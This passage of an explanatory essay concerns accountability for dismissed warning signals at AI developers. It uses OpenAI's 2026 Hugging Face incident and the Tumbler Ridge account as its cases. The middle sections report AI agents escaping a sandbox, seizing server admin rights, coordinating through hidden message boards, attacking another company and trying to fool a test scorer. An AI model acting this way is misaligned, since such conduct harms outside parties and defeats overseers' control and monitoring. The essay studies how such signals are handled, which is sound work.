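# Accountability for dismissed warning signals inside AI developers

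## What it means to dismiss a warning and to answer for it

Accountability for dismissed warnings concerns decisions not to act. A warning signal is an automated alert, test result, outside report or employee concern that may indicate a serious problem with an AI model or with how someone is using it. Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, receive these signals steadily. The companies cannot act on all of them, and most turn out to be harmless. Occasionally, though, a signal that staff examined and set aside proves to have been an early sign of serious harm, and people then ask who set it aside and why. Space agencies, carmakers and retailers faced this problem before AI developers did.

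### From detection to closure

Suppose an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) is being tested inside a closed network and starts probing machines unrelated to the test. A monitor detects the activity and alerts an on-call engineer, who reads the logs and judges what the activity means. The engineer then decides what to do with the signal, a decision called the disposition. The engineer can act, for instance by stopping the run. The engineer can also let the run continue and watch it, pass the signal to someone with more authority or different expertise (escalation), or close it. Closing a reviewed signal without action is a dismissal. A dismissed alert leaves the queue and ordinarily isn't reviewed again unless someone looks for it.

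This process can fail at several points. The monitor may have no rule for this kind of probing, so nobody receives an alert. The alert may sit unread behind hundreds of others, in which case the company missed the signal but did not dismiss it. The engineer may read the alert and close it after concluding that the agent is only looking for a software package. Or the engineer may want to stop the run and escalate, but a manager overrules the engineer and lets the run continue.

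A dismissed warning, as meant here, is a signal that somebody reviewed and closed, whether that was the first reviewer or a superior who overrode the reviewer's objection. It differs from an undetected signal, which better monitors help with, and from an unread one, which more reviewers or fewer alerts help with. Whoever dismissed the warning had information and decided against acting on it. For example, on-call staff at OpenAI let an evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The boundary is somewhat blurry, because a ten-second glance formally counts as review, and a decision to watch becomes a dismissal in practice if nobody looks again.

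Some warning signals come from tests that a developer runs to find trouble. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. An OpenAI technical report of August 2026 describes one called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. OpenAI runs it without the filters that normally block such work, to estimate the most the model could do. Developers compare results like these with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. A finding that the model falls short of the threshold can end the inquiry, and so can work as a dismissal. The developer usually makes that finding about its own product, an arrangement that Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary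 on the release of an OpenAI model, likens to a company grading its own homework.

### Why most dismissals are right

Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks in a month, and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern.

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Total |
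|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| No alert | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,009 alerts, 9 (0.9%) are real. The share is this low because harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, not because the monitor is bad. With so many harmless runs, even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

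A reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 99.1% of the time and would let all nine dangerous runs through, so we can learn almost nothing about a reviewer's care from the share of dismissals that turn out to be correct. A good reviewer who correctly clears 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly clears just one real alert would close 951 alerts, 950 of them rightly. The mistaken dismissal may have looked much like the others at the time.

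A signal that is probably false may still be unsafe to close, because a sound dismissal depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. If an alert has a 0.9% chance of being real, and stopping the run would prevent the harm, then stopping makes sense whenever the harm would be more than about 112 times as bad as the interruption. A break-in at another company could easily be that bad, but a typing error in a report would not be.

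### Judging the decision after the harm

Investigators start with the one closure that went wrong, and they know what followed. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports three experiments on how such knowledge affects judgment. In the first, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn the ending. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so three of the four received a false ending. In all 24 comparisons, students gave the outcome they had been told a higher average probability than students who knew no ending gave it. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Students who knew no ending gave a British victory an average probability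 of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave great weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, while those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it much less. Of the study's findings, this one bears most directly on warnings. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

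Telling people to disregard the ending hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students were told to answer as they would have without knowing it, and the rise was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. Of the 94, those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An investigator who asks what a reviewer could have seen at the time has much the same task.

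Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original study and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; the effect across all comparisons pooled was 0.12. Both failed replications included questions about depressive symptoms, and their reports describe the null result in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent. The direction of the effect seems credible, but the original figures are a poor guide to its size.

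Even when everyone agrees on the odds, people can show outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated this bias by giving participants the exact probabilities. In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated this and similar decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

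In another of the five experiments, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing gambles for both of them. They were more willing to let the classmate keep choosing after a win and less willing after a loss, even in a version where the classmate who lost had reasoned better than the one who won. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical experiment online with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected how people judged decisions, with effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not matter. The participants in these studies were students and online volunteers reading short descriptions. A professional inquiry has more time and evidence, so the effect sizes may not apply there.

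Outcome bias also benefits careless people. A reviewer who closes an alert unread will look competent if no harm follows. An organisation that examines only the dismissals that ended in harm will punish some reasonable decisions and miss most of the bad ones.

Outcomes can still be relevant, however. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often does not know what the decision maker knew, and that a bad result is then fair evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision maker has reason to mislead. Their objection to judging by outcomes applies where the judge already has all the relevant information. AI developers therefore have a practical reason to record why they closed a signal. A good record lets an inquiry assess the decision on the evidence available at the time, instead of relying mostly on the outcome and the recollections of people with something to lose.

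### Explaining a decision and being punished for it

People who say that someone should "answer for" dismissing a warning may mean that the person owes an explanation or deserves a penalty. Mark Bovens offers a way to separate these meanings in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about European public institutions. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must tell the forum what he or she did and justify it. The forum can then ask questions and reach a judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

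Answerability is the duty to explain and justify. Bovens requires that some consequence, such as a sanction, be possible, though it need not occur. Without that possibility, the actor is only volunteering information. Some scholars disagree and count reporting, justification and debate as sufficient. Bovens's requirement is mild, since bad publicity qualifies and the consequence can come from a different body than the one that asked the questions. But publication alone does not meet it, because no particular forum has to examine what the company published. A developer that releases a frank account of an incident has been open about it, but whether it has answered for the incident depends on who can question the account and what they can do next.

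Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to AI developers in *Who Can Say No?* They want consequences to include correction and institutional change as well as penalties, and they warn that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." They also want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome, by checking whether the decision maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. They acknowledge that the theories behind their proposal do not establish that it would work.

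Penalizing every bad outcome would mostly punish people who made sensible decisions that turned out badly. It would also lead reviewers to protect themselves by escalating everything, leaving their managers with the same 1,009 alerts. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. But never finding anyone at fault would protect reviewers who close alerts without reading them. Some industries therefore adopt a just culture, a policy that protects honest errors and the reporting of them, but not recklessness or concealment.

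### Three questions for any dismissal

**What was recorded?** A useful record contains the evidence the reviewer saw, the explanation they settled on, what remained uncertain, and why they closed the alert. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to exist before anyone acts on the decision, because an objection logged afterwards shows only that someone heard it, not that it could have changed anything. They also propose measuring the time between a significant signal and an adequate assessment of it. At five minutes each, notes on the 951 closures in the example would take about 80 hours a month, so it makes sense for a developer to write one line for routine alerts and fuller reasoning for those where an error would have serious consequences.

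**What would have reopened the matter?** A reopening trigger is an event or date, fixed in advance, that forces a new review of a closed signal. A second alert on the same run can be a strong reason to reopen it. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates checks the 1,009 flagged runs, it will flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous ones and about 1 of the 1,000 harmless ones. The chance that a run is dangerous therefore rises from 0.9% after one alert to about 89% after two. The true increase would be smaller, because real monitors are rarely independent and the same harmless quirk may set off both. Still, a reviewer can be right to close the first alert and a colleague badly wrong to close the second without looking back at the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it," and here someone must still decide whether the trigger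 has fired.

The **decision owner** is the identified person who has authority over how a warning is handled and can later be asked to explain the decision. This person is hard to find in a large organisation, because an alert may pass through an engineer, a security team, a research lead and an executive, each of whom decides part of the response. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens considers the last of these the fairest way to assign blame, though it demands the most of the forum, which must work out who did what. Naming an owner beforehand makes that easier, but it can also produce a scapegoat if the person named is simply whoever was on duty. An engineer who has authority to close alerts but not to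 stop a run can explain why an alert was closed, but the manager who withheld the authority to stop the run has to explain why the engineer could not stop it.

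## OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until 20 July, although its staff had come across related behaviour three times since May. Each time, the agents' work either continued or resumed within days.

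Most of what the public knows about those occasions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. It gives a minute-by-minute account of the agents' actions but only a few sentences on what staff thought and decided. In those sentences the company is describing its own conduct, and the one outside review of the incident did not examine them.

### What staff saw and did

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach. They could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server. The agents shared a login to this server and could leave files there for one another. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

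| Date (2026) | Who saw it, and what they saw | What they concluded | What they did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team: an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 46 days before the intrusion |
| 27 June | On-call responders: a sweep of the internal network, traced to agents using the board | The run did not have to stop | Let it continue | 14 days before |
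| 5 July | Incident responders: an outage, then signs of a break-in on the package server | Someone had administrator-level control of the server | Rebuilt the server; tests restarted on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Security staff: unusual requests to login and permission systems | Unexpected model behaviour, linked to Hugging Face a day later | Stopped the tests | 8 days after it began |

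OpenAI gives the late-May sighting one sentence in its chronology. It does not identify the team, explain what the team made of the behaviour, or disclose whether anyone passed the news on. The team saw the signal, but it is impossible to tell whether they dismissed it, decided to keep watching, or noticed something odd and went back to work.

More is public about the alert on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines on a network for one that will accept a connection. Responders correctly traced the sweep to a run of the ExploitGym hacking test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a network pivot to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

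They may not have seen the most serious part. On the evening of 26 June, agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI does not mention anyone finding an unauthorised account before 5 July. In the meantime, the agents installed plug-ins on the server, and from 29 June they could run their own commands on it.

The agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and the plug-ins. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after OpenAI opened a security incident. The team also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI reported the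 flaw to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The repair held for about two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon agents had set up a new message board, writing their messages in folder names. OpenAI describes no alert between 5 and 19 July, so it missed the intrusion rather than dismissing a warning about it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

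The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation.

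Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and did not warn the researchers running the evaluation. That describes 8 to 18 July well, but it is less accurate for 27 June, when a monitor worked, its alert reached people and they understood where it came from.

### Why the July response did not connect the sightings

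OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. In a blog post that accompanied the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

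Viewed without the earlier sightings, the July incident looked like a server break-in, so the responders asked how the intruder had got in, closed that route and rebuilt the machine. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board, although OpenAI had preserved the old storage. If the leaders had known that agents had been trading techniques for weeks, they would have had reason to ask what the models had learned as well as what was wrong with the server. OpenAI later found that the agents that set up the new board on 8 July ran on a model trained while the old board and the internet access were available. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools, a problem that blocking one route into Artifactory did not address.

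The company suggests that the information was not passed on partly because behaviour like this does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident. This is plausible, since the May team may have seen a model doing something strange, the June responders a noisy hacking test, and the July leaders a compromised server. Each description would have been accurate, but none would have given its author a reason to look for the others.

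A reopening trigger could have exposed the connection without relying on someone to notice it. If OpenAI had required a second security incident on the same system to prompt a review of every alert closed on that system in the past 60 days, the outage of 4 July would have led to a review of the 27 June alert, including the responders' finding about the message board. The review would also have covered the May sighting if someone had logged it. Such a rule needs a searchable record of closed alerts, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it had one.

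### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The public does not know who reviewed the 27 June alert, what criteria they applied or whether they wrote down their reasons. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests that the decision belonged to someone else, but it does not say who received the advice. It also does not say who approved the restart of 7 July or whether that person asked about earlier alerts.

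OpenAI has good reason not to name its on-call engineers, since that would expose junior staff to public anger over a decision that may have followed the company's own instructions. But it could still publish their roles, the criteria and the reasoning, which an outsider would need to judge the decision.

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, described an "unprecedented cyber incident" and credited the company's own security team with discovering the activity (OpenAI, 2026). Neither that post nor the updates of 28 and 29 July mentioned the warning signs staff had seen in May and June, which became public later. The investigation was still under way then, and OpenAI may not yet have established the sequence of events. In August it wrote that it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its earlier responses, so a fuller explanation may follow.

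### Staff warnings about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats described the warnings, citing The New York Times, in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

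This account summarizes a newspaper's reporting, and the executives may have given other reasons, but OpenAI has since confirmed the substance of the employees' concern. Before the incident, its automated monitors read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the intrusion.

The employees' warning was in one respect easier to assess than the alerts, because nobody had to decide whether a pattern in a log was an attack or a harmless quirk. The executives had to decide only whether models this capable should run hacking tests without that kind of monitoring. Their dismissal of the warning is also the only one in the sequence for which a reason has been publicly reported. The reply, as reported, addresses only the downside of better monitoring and leaves out the risk of going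 without it. Speed is a legitimate consideration, and many complaints that a company is moving too fast are never followed by a disaster, but a good record of the decision would have covered the risk too. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier congressional letter on 31 August.

### The outside review and the questions from Congress

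OpenAI invited two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI analysing more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

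The review is far more informative about the agents than about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which includes the 27 June alert. But the seven agreed questions all concerned the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and remedies. Several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, but the reviewers do not record when those researchers first learned of this.

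OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, although METR states that, apart from redactions flagged in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Because of the volume of material, the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out deception in its analysis. These limits affect the findings about the agents. The review could not settle whether the 27 June decision was reasonable, because nobody had asked the reviewers to examine it.

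METR has since urged AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. An inquiry into dismissed warnings would also need the incident logs and interviews with the people who closed the alerts. Some people who could help reconstruct events have already left OpenAI. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, two of the three safety researchers the company fired in October had worked on the incident investigation, one of them as METR's technical contact.

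In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic representative from Texas, called OpenAI's answers insufficient and listed nine unresolved matters, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access, whether staff had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests, and how the company had classified the models under its own safety policy. Casar also alleges that after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, "evaluations were allowed to continue." That is accurate for June but somewhat unfair for July, when OpenAI took the server offline and restarted its tests two days later. None of the nine items covers who made the 27 June decision or on what grounds.

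Three senators followed within days. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026) requests records and objects to OpenAI's reported restrictions on the outside review. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and published report.

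Bovens's test of accountability is whether a forum can question the actor and impose consequences. A subpoena depends less on the company's willingness to answer than a legislator's letter, which depends largely on it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its internal documents. If a written reason for the 27 June decision exists, a subpoena is more likely than another letter to bring it out.

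### How far hindsight and novelty excuse the decisions

OpenAI's defence relies on hindsight and on the novelty of what the agents did. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the blog post of the same day, it writes that they "should have," which admits a mistake and not only that an earlier response was possible.

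The responders on 27 June have a substantial defence. They looked for a cause and found one that seemed to explain the alert. ExploitGym instructs agents to find and exploit security flaws, so a network sweep during a run might look like an agent doing its job a little too broadly. Agents were also already known to cheat in tests, mostly by looking up answers. OpenAI describes the July events as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking systems without authorisation, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The attack surprised at least one specialist, an outside investigator who wrote an essay entitled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight are another reason for caution, since everyone who reads about the June alert now knows what happened in July. OpenAI has also not published how many similar alerts its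 staff closed in June without any harm following.

This defence is fairly strong for the message board in late May, because an agent leaving notes on a server would have seemed more odd than alarming. It is weaker for the forbidden internet access that the same team saw. OpenAI had cut those agents off from the internet on purpose, so the team could have realised that the barrier had failed without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. Telling the security team would have taken very little effort.

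By 27 June the message board was about six weeks old, and people at OpenAI had already seen it, though the on-call staff may not have known that. They did know that the agents were using Artifactory to reach other machines. Whether they should have stopped the run depends on details OpenAI has not disclosed, such as how far they thought the agents could get and what their instructions were. The public evidence does not show that they acted unreasonably. But they could have passed their finding to someone senior even while letting the run continue, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that the finding reached the people who ran the response eight days later.

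The hindsight defence is weakest for the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI had confirmed an administrator-level compromise of its own server. Staff had also seen agents communicate secretly, reach the internet and use the server to move through the network. Leaders needed to hear from their colleagues to put these facts together, but they did not need foresight. Hindsight is therefore a better defence for individuals who closed or overlooked a single signal than for the organisation, which had no reliable way to combine the signals.

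### The new rules and the burden of proof

In August, OpenAI announced that it was drawing up severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The late-May sighting involved both, so under such a list the team would have had to report it regardless of how important they thought it was.

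The company also plans to define who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. This would make clear who is responsible for decisions like those of 27 June and 7 July. It would also help an engineer who sees a problem but lacks the authority to stop the run, provided that someone with that authority is on call.

OpenAI has now connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for violations of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

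On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, and anyone who disagreed would have had to make a case for stopping. Under the new rule, whoever wants a run to continue has to show that the alert is false. If the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is after half an hour, the run now stops, whereas before it would have continued.

How cautious this rule is depends on what "conclusively" means. If staff take it to mean 99% confidence, they will pause a run whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1%. That is sensible when the harm could be a break-in at another company and the team can restart a paused test. The same standard would work poorly for the thousands of minor alerts a developer receives, which is presumably why OpenAI limits it to the most severe.

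The rule should also leave a more useful record. A later reviewer can test the factual claim "This is a false positive" more easily than "Stopping is not required", which doesn't show what the original reviewer believed. However, none of the changes OpenAI lists requires staff to record why they cleared an alert or sets a date for reviewing it again.

The rule could have helped with the 19 July alert. If staff had received a page at 12:03 UTC and paused the evaluations at 12:33, they would have acted about two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. They would still have been in time if the notification had taken another 30 minutes. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed some unusual requests to its login systems as an alert of the highest severity, which is far from certain.

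The result for 27 June is less clear because it depends on what counts as a false positive. A security responder might use the term for any alert that does not involve an intruder. By that standard the port sweep was a false positive, since it came from OpenAI's own test, and the responders could have established this within 30 minutes. A safety researcher might instead ask whether the agents had gone beyond what the test allowed, and by that standard the alert was real. The severity triggers could settle the matter by making unauthorised coordination a reason to escalate even when staff know which test it came from. Without such a definition, the same people could follow the new rule and reach the same decision. The rule is also tied to the chain-of-thought monitors, whereas the June alert came from a network security tool and the May sighting from a team of people. OpenAI's planned escalation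 protocol is meant to cover what employees notice, but the company has not applied the 30-minute limit to it.

In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late October, Constantin reports, it announced that the monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. That would leave ample time for a 30-minute decision. But the test was favourable, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make its monitoring techniques better at catching the same kinds of behaviour. A replay also can't show what the person paged would decide. Nearly two weeks before the replayed alert, which would have come around 9 or 10 July, on-call staff had read an accurate alert about the same kind of activity and let the run continue.

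## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 to February 2026

In June 2025, a year before the port sweep, an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence. OpenAI staff reviewed the warning, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI has not disclosed the test it applied in the port sweep, but in this case it says the account did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

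### What OpenAI has confirmed and what others allege

The Wall Street Journal made the story public in *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. Some employees saw these as a sign of real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. A spokeswoman confirmed that the company had considered reporting the activity but said it did not meet the company's criterion of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

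OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that human reviewers had to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. According to the letter, the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold." The letter does not mention any disagreement among staff.

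Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes later lawsuits in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators and that Sam Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played any part.

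| | OpenAI's own account | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources | The lawsuits' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | An automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed it | The user described gun violence over several days | The system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Staff opinion | The company considered a police report | About a dozen people debated it, and some urged a report | The investigators recommended a report |
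| The decision | The case did not meet the threshold, so OpenAI only banned the account | Leaders decided against a report | Lehane or someone under Lehane overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |

British Columbia has also sued, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. But Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province cites the people who spoke to the Journal, so the complaint does not independently confirm the newspaper's account.

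It matters whether "some employees" or the investigators as a team wanted a report. If the staff were split, the leaders had to choose between two opinions, but if the investigators had agreed to recommend a report, the leaders overrode the people whose job was to assess threats. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many reviewers were on each side, without naming them.

### The second account and the attack

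After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not detect this account. O'Leary writes that the company discovered it only after the shooter's name had become public.

On 10 February, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts another 27 people wounded. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the attack and gave them the second account when it found it. By then, about eight months had passed since its staff read the first set of conversations.

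### Whether the threshold was wrong or wrongly applied

OpenAI acted on the warning by banning the account, which dealt with the breach of its rules. But it closed the question of whether the user was a danger to other people without acting on it, so that part of the decision was a dismissal.

O'Leary's letter says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. Staff presumably gave those details more weight under the older criteria. If so, a reviewer could follow the criteria correctly and still close the case of a user who wrote about shootings for days without naming a school or a date.

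The requirement of imminence is harder to defend. The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who was certain that this user would eventually kill someone might have had to say that the danger was not imminent. The test is reasonable for deciding whether to call an emergency line tonight, but it works badly for a danger that builds over months. Staff must wait to report until the violence is close, and the ban cut off the conversations that might have shown them it was getting closer. A single threshold for "serious physical harm" also ignores scale, because a possible school shooting deserves a report at a much lower probability than a possible fistfight.

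The other possibility is that the rule was adequate and OpenAI misapplied it. If the investigators did find a credible threat to real people, the leaders must have rejected that finding or relied on imminence alone. The wording of the rule has also hardly changed. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI still promises to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." Yet O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the same account under the current protocol, so the decision depends on what evidence staff accept as meeting the rule.

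Based on public information, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI read its threshold too narrowly. Whether individual reviewers also made a mistake depends on what the conversations said. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If ChatGPT gave this advice before the June review, the conversations may have been harder for staff to interpret because Van Rootselaar had followed it.

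OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account to the police under its new criteria also deserves some caution. Everyone who applies those criteria to this case knows how it ended, and outcome bias makes a referral look like the obvious choice. A better test would mix the June conversations with several hundred other closed cases and give them to reviewers who did not recognise any of them. It would show whether the new criteria identify this account and how many harmless users OpenAI would refer to the police by using them.

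### What became of the disagreement

A dozen people debated the account, which is a lot of attention for content moderation. The process brought the warning to people who took it seriously, and some of them argued for reporting the account.

The disagreement among staff was itself evidence, because when several trained people read the same messages and think someone may be killed, the risk is at least uncertain, even if their colleagues are unconvinced. OpenAI could have treated the split as a reason to ask an outside threat-assessment specialist, or to look at the case again after a month. Nothing it has published suggests that it did either. The debate ended in a yes-or-no decision on the referral, and O'Leary's letter presents a single company position.

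OpenAI has not said who made that decision. Kwon told Bond that the investigations team and the legal department report to Kwon. If that was also true in June 2025, Kwon is the executive best placed to explain the decision, even if someone else made it. It is also unclear whether anyone wrote down the dissenters' arguments and the reasons for rejecting them, as banks often do when they decide not to report a customer.

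The April post describes a right of appeal for users who think OpenAI was wrong to ban an account. It mentions no similar route for a reviewer who thinks the company should have called the police. The person in danger cannot appeal either, because they don't know the case exists.

### Why nothing reopened the case

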